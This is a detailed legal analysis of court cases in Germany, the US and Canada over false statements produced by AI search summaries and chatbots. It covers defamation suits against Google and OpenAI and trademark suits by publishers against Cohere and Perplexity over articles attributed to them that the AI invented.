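The court rejected part of the publishers' case. It thought the claim that they worked with a debt collection agency was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. It also refused to ban a statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, because it found no such statement in either overview. That finding is hard to reconcile with the first overview as LG München I reproduced it, which ended by warning of a known scheme that did exactly this.

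Google must keep the prohibited claims out of these overviews or risk a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court refused to limit the order to Germany. Google argued that the disputed text had already disappeared, but it had not made a binding promise to keep it from returning, and its own system might generate it again.

This is an interim order, based on affidavits and documents without a full trial. Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

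### A contrary view in Berlin

Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026) described the same product very differently. A perfume distributor complained that AI Overviews and Google's conversational AI Mode named cheaper imitations of its branded perfumes when users asked for "scent twins". It lost its trademark and unfair competition claims.

The Berlin court held that Google had not presented the answers as its own content. It thought a reasonably attentive user would recognize them as a new format for search results, even without a disclaimer. It also found that Google did not steer the content of the answers, which depended on what other people had published. The Munich court had said that only Google could influence the algorithms. Both descriptions are partly right, since Google decides how its system selects and combines sources but does not choose the individual sentences.

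The courts disagreed partly because the claims were different. A company infringes a trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, so the Berlin court had to decide whether users would connect Google's business with the perfumes. But someone can believe a false accusation in an AI Overview even if they understand that it summarizes other people's websites. The Berlin court also found that the websites did compare the products in this way, whereas the Munich publishers complained about connections that no website had made.

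*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an article from the German law firm Grünecker, prefers the Berlin approach. It warns that treating every answer as the provider's own statement could encourage companies to block too much. It also suggests that the most important part of the Munich judgment for search companies may be the duty to check an overview against its sources after a complaint.

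Earlier German decisions mostly support the Munich decision. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court rejected a complaint by plastic surgeons about an AI Overview on a medical procedure. It found, according to PPC Land, that the overview was not false when read in full, but accepted that Google could be liable for a false one. Later that month, a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication. In May 2026, an appeals court in Hamm found a similar responsibility under unfair competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees these rulings as converging. The Berlin decision casts doubt on that, and the Hamm appeal may let the Federal Court of Justice resolve the disagreement.

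Canadian courts may have to answer the same question in Ashley MacIsaac's pending suit against Google in Ontario, over an AI Overview that allegedly associated him with criminal offences. Canada has no general equivalent of Section 230, and its defamation law does not normally require proof of fault. In *Crookes v. Newton* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada held that merely linking to a defamatory page does not publish its contents, but that a person who repeats the defamatory content along with the link can be liable. An AI Overview puts its own text next to the links, so that ruling seems more likely to help MacIsaac than Google.

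### Would the Munich reasoning reach a faithful summary?

The table applies the Munich court's reasons to a hypothetical case in which the Gazette names the wrong roofer and an AI Overview accurately paraphrases the mistake.

| The Munich court's reason | Does it apply to a faithful summary of the false article? |
|---|---|
| Google's system chose the wording and structure | Yes |
| The statement appears in none of the linked pages | No, the Gazette made it |
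| Google can compare the overview with its sources | Yes, but the comparison would reveal no error |
| The injured business has nobody else to sue | No, it can sue the Gazette |
| An AI Overview is not essential for using the internet | Yes |
| Readers may believe the overview without opening the links | Yes |

The court's main reason does not apply, and neither does the concern about leaving the business without a remedy. An appeals court could therefore uphold the injunction and limit the ruling to statements the sources do not support.

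But one passage of the judgment goes further, and its reasoning would make every paraphrase Google's own statement, even a faithful one. Google argued that some of the accusations, such as ignoring written inquiries, came from customer reviews and that it had only made them available. Munich Regional Court I replied that Google had adopted these claims by formulating its own statements from them, since the reviews did not contain that exact wording. The court did not ask whether the new wording had changed the meaning.

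This fits poorly with the court's discussion of complaints. If Google's duty is to compare an overview with its sources, it would respond to the roofing firm's complaint by checking the overview and would find that it matches them. But if Google has adopted the accusation, it must prove that the attorney general is reviewing complaints against the firm, and it cannot. The Munich judges would probably grant the firm an injunction, because they required Google to prove the facts and would not accept other people's reports as proof. An American court that regarded the summary as the Gazette's information would dismiss the firm's claim, even if Google had ignored its complaints for months.

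## What have US courts decided in defamation suits over AI output?

American judges have so far applied ordinary defamation law to false AI output, asking whether a reader could take the output as fact, whether anyone besides the plaintiff saw it, whether the developer was at fault, and what harm followed. Four cases have gone far enough to compare. OpenAI won one after both sides had gathered evidence. Google is still defending the other three, and no court has decided whether it is liable in any of them.

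### The four cases

Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely accused him of embezzlement in a response to the journalist Frederick Riehl. Riehl sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, and Walters was one of its media spokesmen, the law professor Eric Goldman notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. After reading ChatGPT's summary of a court complaint involving the foundation, Riehl asked it for the full text. Walters calls the text it produced "a complete fabrication", with a wrong case number, in a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy quotes. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false and never published it, according to the ABA Journal. In May 2025, Judge Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have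 taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown fault, and he could not recover damages.

In September 2024, Wolf River Electric's staff discovered a Google AI Overview stating that the company faced a lawsuit from Minnesota's attorney general, "according to recent news reports". The overview cited a Star Tribune article about hidden fees, a customer review, a 2022 publication by the attorney general and a KROC News story from the same day. The last two reported a lawsuit by the attorney general against other solar companies, and Wolf River says in its complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), that neither page mentions Wolf River. If so, Google's system attached a real lawsuit to the wrong company. Another version of the overview stated that the attorney general had sued Wolf River "along with other solar companies", and a third listed it among solar lenders, although it does not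 lend money.

Wolf River is more guarded about the Star Tribune article. It lists several claims in the overview that were not in the article, but does not say the article never mentions the company. Google may therefore find a source for some of the lesser accusations, though the claim about a lawsuit would be much harder to support.

No judge has ruled on whether Google's overview defamed Wolf River. Google tried to move the case to federal court, where large companies generally prefer to defend themselves. In January 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the deadline, which was 30 days after it learned that more than $75,000 was at stake. A letter that came with the complaint on March 14, 2025, put Wolf River's losses at $24.7 million, and Google waited until June 9 to request the move, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google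 Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026).

Robby Starbuck's suit in Delaware concerns 22 outputs that Google's AI products generated between August 14 and October 17, 2025. According to one, he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. According to others, he had abused an ex-wife who does not exist. Judge Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss the case on July 24, 2026.

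James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he then agreed to work undercover in prison to help the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer. His memoir about the operation became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*. In May and June 2025, AI Overviews stated that Keene was serving life without parole, in one version for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the amended complaint quotes one overview as adding "according to Wikipedia".

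On September 14, 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in northern Illinois allowed Keene's claims over three overviews about the life sentence to go forward. He dismissed a claim over a fourth, which stated that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking". Keene's guilty plea makes that statement hard to call false, even though his conviction has since been expunged. On October 14, Keene filed an amended complaint that added overviews from 2026. Google had not answered it as of October 15.

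None of these four cases involves a simple distortion of the right document about the right person, but the two mischaracterization suits on Volokh's list do. One of those two suits arises from charges that the Securities and Exchange Commission brought against Sergii Grybniak. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) points out that newspapers often face the same sort of claim.

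### Why refusing to dismiss a case is not a finding of liability

When a defendant moves to dismiss, the judge assumes that everything in the complaint is true and decides whether it would amount to a legal wrong. If the case continues, the parties enter discovery, in which they exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. Either side can then seek summary judgment, which a judge grants if the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide.

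| Case | Latest ruling | What the judge relied on | Is the developer liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Summary judgment, May 2025 | Testimony, documents and an expert's evidence | No |
| Wolf River's suit against Google | Return to state court, January 2026 | The dates of a letter and a court filing | Undecided |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Refusal to dismiss, July 2026 | Starbuck's allegations | Undecided |
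| *Keene v. Google* | Refusal to dismiss most of the claim, September 2026 | Keene's allegations | Undecided |

Walters also got past a motion to dismiss in January 2024, when the Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* let the suit proceed without giving reasons. Sixteen months later, the same court ruled against Walters on every ground that mattered. The outcome changed because of evidence about what Riehl had seen and believed, and nobody has yet gathered such evidence about the people who read Google's statements on Starbuck or Keene.

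Starbuck also benefited from suing in Delaware. Federal courts require a plaintiff's account to be plausible, which is more than possible but less than probable. Delaware's state courts require only that the plaintiff could conceivably recover, which Adams described as closer to mere possibility. Volokh and Bambauer describe these pleading rules as unusually permissive in *Can AI Libel You?* Google argued that defamation plaintiffs must meet a higher standard because courts should end weak libel suits early. The judge traced that idea to federal decisions and found no Delaware ruling adopting it.

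The *Starbuck* opinion therefore relies heavily on what was possible. Google's AI may have correctly counted the people it had misled, and Starbuck's letters may have reached the right employees. A federal judge might have accepted some of this too, but would have had to find it plausible. Keene met the federal standard, so the parts of his ruling about how ordinary people read AI Overviews are probably more useful to future plaintiffs, although the opinion binds no other court.

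In its *Starbuck* motion, Google assumed, for purposes of the motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, and argued that Starbuck had failed to allege publication, actual malice and damages. Judge Adams therefore took no position on whether Starbuck's claims were viable in "the murky waters of defamation law in this context". Google can still argue later that a statement no human wrote is not defamation, and the opinion is not a precedent against that argument.

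Starbuck's earlier case against Meta produced no ruling on the law either. He sued over false statements by Meta's chatbot that he had taken part in the January 6 riot and had ties to the QAnon conspiracy theory. He and Meta settled in August 2025, and Meta took him on as an adviser, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. His job was to help combat "ideological and political bias" in the chatbot. The exact terms are secret, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, so outsiders cannot tell how much the settlement reflected the strength of his claim. As of October 2025, no American court had awarded damages in a defamation suit over a chatbot, according to The Wall Street Journal, cited in the same article. None of the later rulings in these four cases awarded any.

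### Does a warning stop a reasonable reader from believing the output?

OpenAI's terms of use warned Riehl not to rely on ChatGPT's output "as a sole source of truth or factual information", according to a commentary from the think tank AEI. If such a notice were enough by itself, developers could end almost any suit by putting one on every page. Goldman similarly says of *Walters* that if the disclaimers are sufficient, there is nothing left to litigate.

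But Judge Cason had much more than a general disclaimer to consider. Quinn Emanuel lists four facts that the court emphasized:

- ChatGPT warned Riehl that it could not access the document.
- OpenAI's terms stated that outputs might be inaccurate.
- Riehl had a copy of the actual complaint.
- He quickly recognized that the output was fabricated.

Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses", and the version he used had no information from after the lawsuit was filed. The court considered what a reasonable reader in his position would have thought, and few readers know as much about a chatbot's weaknesses as he did.

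The first fact on the list seems the most important, because a message that the system has not read the document gives the user a specific reason to distrust its summary. A general warning that AI can make mistakes appears with accurate answers too, so users can't tell from it which answers to doubt. A court would be unlikely to excuse a newspaper for a false accusation just because a line under its masthead read "may contain errors". Developers can fairly reply that many people already know chatbots are usually less reliable than newspapers. That argument is stronger for an experienced user like Riehl than for someone who has only typed a name into Google.

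Google made the disclaimer central to its defence in *Keene*. In a brief filed in January 2026, it argued that disclaimers would keep ordinary users from believing that AI Overviews conveyed facts, according to Law360's *Google* (2026). It called the overviews "starting points" for research and pointed to a notice that they "may include mistakes". Keene replied that his lawyer had run test searches and seen no notice. Judge Durkin treated this as a factual dispute and analyzed the case as though there had been no disclaimer, so he did not decide whether a visible one would have protected Google.

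Google also argued that readers could have clicked on the Wikipedia page and seen that it did not mention a life sentence. The judge answered that Google had cited no case in which a link to correct information cured a false statement, and that readers with no reason to doubt an overview often would not look further. The users in Pew's data rarely clicked on links inside AI summaries, which supports his second point. In his view, a citation makes an overview more believable, because readers assume that the overview summarizes facts in the cited source. The Munich court had also given little weight to readers' ability to check the links.

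The other argument relied on *Walters*. Judge Durkin distinguished a person using a search engine from Riehl, who had asked a chatbot to write something for him and had seen repeated signs that it was wrong. Someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google wants a fact and has not asked for AI output. According to Reason, the judge quoted Google's description of its search engine as connecting people to "relevant and reliable information".

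This distinction between chatbots and search is sensible for now but may not last. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) suggests that the Georgia court's view of the reasonable user will become harder to sustain as people use generative AI in everyday and professional decisions. Chatbots also search the web and cite sources, so a user may have the same reasons to trust a chatbot's answer as to trust an AI Overview. A court could avoid the problem by looking at what the particular user saw, regardless of the product.

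Judge Adams rejected the disclaimer argument in *Starbuck* because the complaint did not mention the disclaimers and Google had not attached them. Adams did not know their wording or who had seen them, and declined Google's request to accept their contents as established facts without evidence.

The Delaware and Georgia courts also disagreed about whether a reader must have believed the statement. Riehl never believed that anyone had accused Walters of embezzlement, and the Georgia court treated this as a further reason why the output did not defame Walters. Delaware law requires only that a reader would understand the statement to be defamatory. Starbuck's claim could therefore survive even if everyone who read the outputs doubted them, though their doubts would make it harder to prove damage to his reputation.

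A homeowner who looks up the roofing firm and reads that the attorney general has sued it is much more like Keene's friends and relatives than like Riehl. The homeowner wants a fact, has no court documents, and sees what looks like a summary of a local newspaper. A small notice below the answer might help Google a little, but *Walters* offers no strong reason to think it would defeat the firm's claim.

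### Who must have read the output?

A statement that only the plaintiff has seen cannot damage anyone's reputation. Plaintiffs in AI cases can easily produce screenshots, but many of these come from the plaintiffs' own searches. Plaintiffs still have to show that someone else received the same falsehood.

Riehl's conversation satisfied the publication requirement, since one reader can be enough. But a plaintiff gains little when that reader checks the accusation and keeps it to himself, as Riehl did. The law firm Benesch also asks whether the developer, the user or nobody counts as the publisher of an answer that exists only because a user typed a particular prompt. Responding to Starbuck's suit, a Google spokesman said that a creative enough user can get a chatbot to say something misleading. That is a good objection if someone has coaxed a chatbot into producing a libel in order to sue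 over it, but a poor one when an ordinary person searches for a name and gets an accusation back.

Starbuck has offered little proof of publication. He alleged that his children and colleagues received the outputs. He also described, without naming them, a woman who asked him whether an AI tool was right that he faced assault allegations and another person who believed, because of an AI tool, that he had taken part in the Capitol riot. Google objected that he had not identified these people or explained how they came to see the statements. Adams held that a general description of the recipients was enough at this stage. At the hearing, Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged that the two would eventually have to be named and questioned, and called this "probably our problem at that stage".

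His larger claim was that Google's AI had told him it gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users. Adams used this figure to connect the 22 outputs to readers other than Starbuck. If it was accurate, millions of people had received something false about him, and the judge could infer that some had received the statements in the complaint. This inference is generous, because even an exact figure could include users who received only other falsehoods, and a chatbot that varies its answers might have given some of the 22 accusations only to Starbuck.

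The judge was right, however, that a plaintiff cannot be expected to describe how each of millions of readers came across a statement. The opinion cites *Fernandez v. RentGrow*, a 2024 Fourth Circuit decision, for the rule that courts presume publication when an article appears in a periodical with a circulation. An AI Overview that Google shows to everyone who searches for a company's name resembles such an article. A chatbot's reply in a private conversation is different, so its developer could reasonably insist on evidence that someone else received the same reply. Google's records might provide that evidence, and Starbuck can request them in discovery.

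Keene has a firmer basis for this part of his claim. He alleged that family members, friends and acquaintances saw the first two overviews, and his amended complaint names people who, he says, saw the same or similar results. Wolf River can point to a customer who raised the overview with the company before cancelling a contract, and who could testify to both reading the statement and the cancellation.

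### Whose fault is it when no employee wrote the words?

Because there is no reporter or editor to question, plaintiffs have looked for fault in how the AI company built its product or responded to complaints.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing ChatGPT at all, because it knew that ChatGPT would sometimes produce made-up information. Judge Cason replied that this would be strict liability, under which OpenAI could not operate ChatGPT without being liable for every mistake, however careful it was. Ordinary publishers also know that they will make mistakes, and the judge noted that Walters had found no case in which that knowledge alone made a publisher negligent.

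The court did not hold that OpenAI's precautions would always suffice. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done or where OpenAI had fallen short. He had no deposition testimony, documents or expert report on the subject, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. OpenAI's expert, Dr. White, called its efforts to prevent such errors "industry-leading", and Walters did not rebut that testimony. A better-prepared plaintiff could bring an expert to explain which checks were available and what they cost.

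According to AEI's commentary, the outcome is useful because it gives developers a reason to reduce errors if doing so protects them. Goldman is more skeptical of measuring care by industry practice. OpenAI largely sets that practice and so will usually meet it, while smaller companies may not be able to afford the same measures. Plaintiffs could also argue that the whole industry should have adopted some newer technique, but the evidence this requires would make cases slower and more expensive.

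Wolf River is probably a private plaintiff, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, so it may only need to show negligence. It could argue that reasonable care required Google to check the overview against its four sources automatically, which would have shown that the two about the lawsuit did not name the company. This argument is more specific than Walters's complaint that ChatGPT makes things up. Google could answer that automatic checks are unreliable, and the court would then need evidence of how often such a check catches errors and how often it blocks accurate summaries.

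Walters, who put his radio audience at 1.2 million for each 15-minute segment, was a public figure for this dispute, so he also had to prove actual malice. Judge Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the output Riehl got would probably be false. Nobody had complained before ChatGPT produced it, and only Riehl received it.

Adams stated the general rule in *Starbuck* that when the defendant is an organization, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. Combining what different employees knew would not be enough. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) stresses that anything the AI itself may be said to know does not count either.

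### What changes when the company receives a complaint?

Complaining to a company can give it the knowledge that was missing in *Walters*. Starbuck first complained publicly in December 2023, when he tagged Google's chief executive and others in a post on X about false statements by Bard, an earlier Google chatbot. Carla Sonnenberg, a Google employee, contacted him the same day. He posted again in February 2024, and two days later Sonnenberg wrote to him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department later received two letters from Starbuck, dated July 31 and August 12, 2025. The first of the 22 outputs in his suit appeared on August 14.

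Google argued that he had not said what the letters contained or shown that they reached the people who control its AI. Adams had not seen the letters, but noted that Google had not supplied them either. The judge thought it possible that the letters listed the same accusations and reached the employees responsible for the outputs, who could have acted but did not. The judge also would not assume that the legal department had no responsibility for policing AI output, since managing such a product is bound to be a team effort.

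If discovery confirms all of that, Starbuck will have strong evidence. The letters will be less useful if they only complained in general terms that Google's AI was lying about him. An employee who learns that the system falsely linked Starbuck to a white supremacist does not learn from this that a later claim about a shooting is false. Starbuck can answer that, after repeated warnings, Google should have distrusted everything its system produced about him. That is a reasonable argument for recklessness, but it goes beyond the usual inquiry into what the publisher believed about the particular statement.

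The first output came two days after the second letter, so a jury might accept that Google had not had time to act on it, but the last came more than two months after. The letters might therefore help Starbuck prove actual malice for the October outputs but not the August ones, unless Google had already learned of the same accusations from the July letter. The older posts about Bard are weaker evidence because they concerned other statements by an earlier product. Adams still kept them in the case because Google had combined Bard with Gemini, and the two might share a fault.

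Keene sent Google two complaints in late May 2025 and at least one more after June 27. He alleges that Google apologized each time and blamed an AI error. According to Bot Mutiny, he adds that an overview on June 15, 2026, repeated a statement cited in the original suit, that he was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. Keene counts as a limited public figure and must prove actual malice. An apology followed by the same falsehood a year later is better evidence of malice than anything Walters had, because Google could hardly claim to believe that Keene was in prison.

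It still leaves open whether the responsible employees knew that the statement would return. They may have made a correction that failed, which would look more like carelessness than recklessness, or they may have apologized and changed nothing. Keene's other new examples include overviews that called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". He denies both descriptions, but Google would not have learned that they were false from his 2025 complaints about a life sentence.

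Unlike a newspaper article, which stays the same until someone changes it, a statement by an AI system may reappear in different words after someone complains about it. Google argued in *Starbuck* that the complaint should have explained how Google could fix the problem. Adams knew of no binding case that required this, and expecting a plaintiff to design a repair for software he cannot inspect would be strange. But the court will eventually need to know what was technically possible, because an employee who tried to stop a falsehood and failed is in a different position from one who ignored it. Whether a duty to act after complaints would be a good general rule is a separate policy question.

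Adams also mentioned the allegation that Google's AI fabricated its sources, since courts have treated fabrication as evidence of actual malice. Those precedents concern human publishers, and a reporter who invents a source knows that it does not exist. A language model can produce a plausible title for a nonexistent article without any employee knowing, so fabricated sources are weak evidence of the state of mind of people at Google unless someone there had learned that the system was inventing sources about Starbuck and left it running.

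### Why a chatbot's "admissions" prove little

Starbuck's most striking evidence is the AI's own output, which included the figure of 2.8 million users. He alleges that the output also described a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Sworn testimony to the same effect from a Google engineer would have been much stronger evidence.

A chatbot's statement about its maker has no comparable basis. If a user suggests to a language model that it has been biased, the model may confess because a confession is a likely continuation of the conversation. It normally has no memory of its training and no access to the company's internal discussions about it. It could report how many users had received a statement only if Google had connected it to records of other people's conversations. The precision of the number 2,843,917 is not evidence that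 any of this happened, because a model can generate an exact-looking number as easily as a round one.

Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to believe the AI's output when it incriminated Google, while alleging in the rest of his complaint that the AI constantly produced false statements. These positions don't quite contradict each other, since an unreliable source can sometimes be right, but the AI's admission needs support from other evidence.

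Adams held that, without evidence about what Google's AI could do, the court could not rule out that it was able to examine its own design and had reported it correctly, or that it kept an accurate count of its users. The judge made no finding that the admissions were credible. Google suspected that Starbuck had manipulated the AI into making them, but assuming so would have meant drawing an inference against the plaintiff. "Sensational as that theory may be," Adams wrote of Starbuck's argument, it could proceed to discovery. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, takes up the word "sensational" in discussing this way of proving actual malice.

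Starbuck can use discovery to test both admissions by asking for the prompts that led to them, any usage records, and the instructions that Google's staff gave the model. If internal documents show that someone designed the system to harm conservatives, he can rely on those documents instead of the chatbot's admission. If they don't, the admission will be another false statement by Google's AI.

### What harm must the plaintiff show?

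Walters conceded at his deposition that ChatGPT's accusation had caused him no actual damage. He could then seek only presumed damages, which require no proof of harm, and punitive damages. Both required actual malice because the accusation involved a matter of public concern. For punitive damages, Georgia also required him to request a retraction, which he had not done. Goldman thinks Walters should have dropped the suit as soon as he made the concession.

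Starbuck relied on defamation per se, under which some accusations are so serious that the plaintiff need not prove a specific loss. Delaware recognizes this doctrine, but Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, should apply. Tennessee does not presume damages. Adams found that the choice of law did not matter yet, because the Supreme Court of Tennessee held in *West v. Media General* (2001) that humiliation or emotional distress can be enough without financial loss. Starbuck said he feared that someone might attack him or his family because of the accusations, and that this fear grew after the assassination of the political commentator Charlie Kirk. He also said that he had received death threats and that someone had been arrested for threatening to kill him.

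These are serious harms, but Starbuck will have to connect them to Google. He was a controversial activist before August 2025, and people might threaten him for reasons unrelated to an AI's false statements. The two people who approached him may help to show that others took the accusations seriously, but neither is alleged to have threatened him.

Keene is also suing for defamation per se. According to Bot Mutiny, he asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page of his amended complaint and what appears to be $250 million in its request for relief, without explaining the difference. A false report of a life sentence for murder is the kind of accusation that damages a reputation, but neither figure is evidence of how much it damaged his.

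Wolf River has the best evidence of harm. It alleges that a customer raised concerns on March 5, 2025 about the lawsuit described on Google, and cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the statement was false. Google's system also suggested searches such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed the company's name, so customers who had not heard of any lawsuit could come across the claim. Some versions of the overview advised readers to file complaints with the attorney general. PPC Land reports Wolf River's allegation that several customers did, so the false claim about the attorney general's actions may have led to complaints to that office.

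According to The Volokh Conspiracy, these tangible losses and Wolf River's apparent status as a private company give it a considerable advantage over earlier plaintiffs. Its total losses are much less certain than its loss from the single contract. To recover the $110 million or more it seeks, Wolf River will need to separate customers who left because of the overview from those put off by genuine complaints, solar panel prices or a competitor's better offer.

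## Can the outlet whose name was used sue?

An AI summary that credits the Harbor Gazette with a story it never ran can damage the newspaper's reputation as well as the roofing firm's. The firm's defamation suit would not compensate the newspaper, so the newspaper needs its own claim. American publishers have mostly relied on trademark law, because their complaint is about the use of their names. Several have got past early motions, but no court appears to have awarded an outlet anything for a false attribution by an AI system.

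### Three claims under the Lanham Act

A trademark is a name or symbol that tells buyers who supplies a product. The Lanham Act, the main federal trademark statute, gives publishers three possible claims:

- Trademark infringement protects registered marks. The outlet must show that it owns a valid mark, that the AI company used it in commerce without consent, and that this is likely to confuse consumers about who produced or sponsored the company's product.
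- False designation of origin has the same test, but an outlet can also bring this claim over an unregistered name.
- Dilution protects only famous marks. The outlet must show that the AI company began using the mark in commerce after it became famous, in a way that is likely to blur its distinctiveness or tarnish its reputation. The outlet does not have to show that anyone was confused.

The Harbor Gazette could sue for trademark infringement if it had registered its name as a trademark, and for false designation of origin even if it hadn't. It is not famous enough to claim dilution.

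An outlet can prove trademark infringement without showing that anyone at the AI company was careless or knew of the error. This is a large advantage over defamation law, under which Mark Walters lost to OpenAI partly because he could not show fault. Good faith is only one of the factors judges may weigh when they assess confusion. In a dilution case, however, the outlet can get only an injunction unless it proves that the company acted wilfully.

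For a trademark claim, the confusion must concern who produced or approved the output. A homeowner who wrongly believes that the attorney general has sued a roofing firm is confused about the firm, and trademark law does not protect either of them from that.

### Invented articles under real publishers' names

The fullest ruling so far comes from the federal court in Manhattan, where most of these suits are pending. In *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, Judge Colleen McMahon allowed fourteen publishers to continue with trademark claims against Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses (McMahon, 2025, *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*). The publishers include Condé Nast, The Atlantic, the Guardian and Politico.

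Customers can run Cohere's model, Command, with or without retrieval. When retrieval is on, the publishers' main complaint is that Command copies their articles, which is a copyright claim. They base their trademark claims on the allegation that, when retrieval is off, a user who asks for a particular article often gets a text that Command has made up entirely, under the publisher's name.

Cohere argued that it had not used the publishers' names in commerce, because customers pay for access to the model rather than for any particular answer, and because each answer goes to one user. McMahon applied the broader test of whether consumers saw the marks in connection with a commercial transaction. The publishers alleged that users saw their marks in the free online trial Cohere offers to attract paying customers. The judge also accepted that a false credit could divert readers and subscribers,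 since people who trust the invented article have less reason to visit the publisher's website.

Cohere then pointed out that the publishers had not identified any confused customers. Courts in New York usually assess confusion with eight factors from a 1961 case about the Polaroid trademark, such as the similarity of the two marks and the sophistication of the buyers. Judge McMahon thought the publishers did not have to address them, because Command had used names indistinguishable from their own. Nothing in the output indicated that the article was false. Some of the publishers' licensing deals with other AI companies were also public, which made users more likely to assume Cohere had one too. The publishers' evidence came from their own investigators, and McMahon considered it enough for now.

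Cohere's last defence was nominative fair use, the rule that anyone may use a brand name to refer to the brand. In 2010, for example, a court allowed eBay to use the word "Tiffany" to describe genuine Tiffany jewellery that people sold on its site. Courts accept such a use if it is necessary to identify the product and doesn't imply that the brand's owner endorses or is affiliated with the user. Cohere said it had used the publishers' names only to identify the articles users had asked for.

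The publishers answered that, by this logic, a company could put Chanel's name on handbags that Chanel had not made. McMahon agreed, writing that nominative fair use does not allow a company "to falsely attribute its own goods to the plaintiff". She stated in a heading that the doctrine does not apply, but in the text below it she was only "doubtful" that it did and left the merits for later, as judges normally do at this stage. Cohere can raise the defence again once there is evidence about what Command produced and who saw it.

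The comparison to a counterfeit handbag works well for a whole article invented under a newspaper's name, because articles are the newspaper's main product. It is less convincing for an AI summary that contains one false sentence about the newspaper's reporting, because a reader can see that the newspaper did not write the summary.

### *The New York Times v. Perplexity*

The case that The New York Times brought against Perplexity in December 2025 is closer to the problem of AI summaries, because Perplexity's product searches the web and links to its sources. The New York Times (2025) quotes Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, describing the product's core tenet as "only say what you can cite". Its main counterexample is an answer about Wirecutter, the newspaper's product review site. When asked which features Wirecutter liked about the Boppy lounger, a cushion for babies, Perplexity's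 chatbot listed several, but Wirecutter had never reviewed the lounger and none of the links led to a Wirecutter review. The manufacturer had recalled the lounger after infant deaths.

The Times added a theory that was not part of the Cohere case. It alleges that Perplexity also misleads users by leaving out parts of articles without telling them, so that they mistake an incomplete version for everything the newspaper published. For example, if Perplexity reports the complaints against the roofing firm but omits the firm's denial, a user may think that the newspaper never printed the denial and was unfair to the firm.

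Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the trademark claims. The Times amended its complaint in March 2026, partly because Perplexity had pointed out that the New York Times Company did not own the Wirecutter and The Athletic marks. The subsidiaries that own them joined the suit, and the amended version includes an example in which Perplexity allegedly credited The Athletic, a sports publication, with fabricated content. In April Perplexity tried again. Perplexity's *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026) makes four main points about the trademark claims:

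- The Times gives no example of an invented statement credited to The New York Times itself, as opposed to Wirecutter or The Athletic, and no example at all of a misleading omission.
- The answers it does show under the newspaper's own name contain a tiny "nytimes" link next to accurate content, which is ordinary nominative fair use and does not suggest that the Times is affiliated with Perplexity.
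- Perplexity never used the marks in its advertising, whereas the publishers suing Cohere had shown their marks in its promotional trial.
- Wirecutter and The Athletic are not famous enough for dilution claims.

The point about omissions is fair. A theory based on what a summary left out needs at least one summary to compare with its article, and the Times says such omissions happen often. The point about small links is also persuasive for accurate answers, since a writer can hardly cite The New York Times without naming it.

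Nominative fair use does not help Perplexity with the Boppy lounger, because it protects references to the brand owner's real product and there was no Wirecutter review to refer to. Perplexity's argument that its answers are not advertising is also weaker because, like Cohere, it offers free answers and sells paid plans to people who like them. A court could therefore treat the free version as a kind of promotion. Perplexity could reply that the free version is a product in its own right, with many users who never pay.

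The Times and the Chicago Tribune, which has a parallel copyright suit, opposed the motion in May. They argued that Perplexity cannot blame users for what its own system generates, according to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025). Judge Loretta Preska had apparently not ruled on it by early December 2026.

### What the other Perplexity suits add

CNN sued Perplexity in May 2026, in a case also before Judge Preska. Its complaint (CNN, 2026) raises the question of affiliation more directly than the Times's does. When asked "What is Comet Plus?", Perplexity's chatbot described the company's subscription as a premium news bundle, with CNN and other outlets "participating as launch partners". CNN says no such access to its content exists.

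Perplexity replies in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Complaint* (2026) that the answer was accurate, because it and CNN had negotiated terms for a partnership effective October 1, 2025, and ended the agreement later. The answer may be accurate as history, but someone asking what a subscription includes wants to know what it includes now. Trademark law covers the confusion caused by falsely stating that an outlet is a current business partner, so this may be CNN's best claim, although it has little to do with misreported news.

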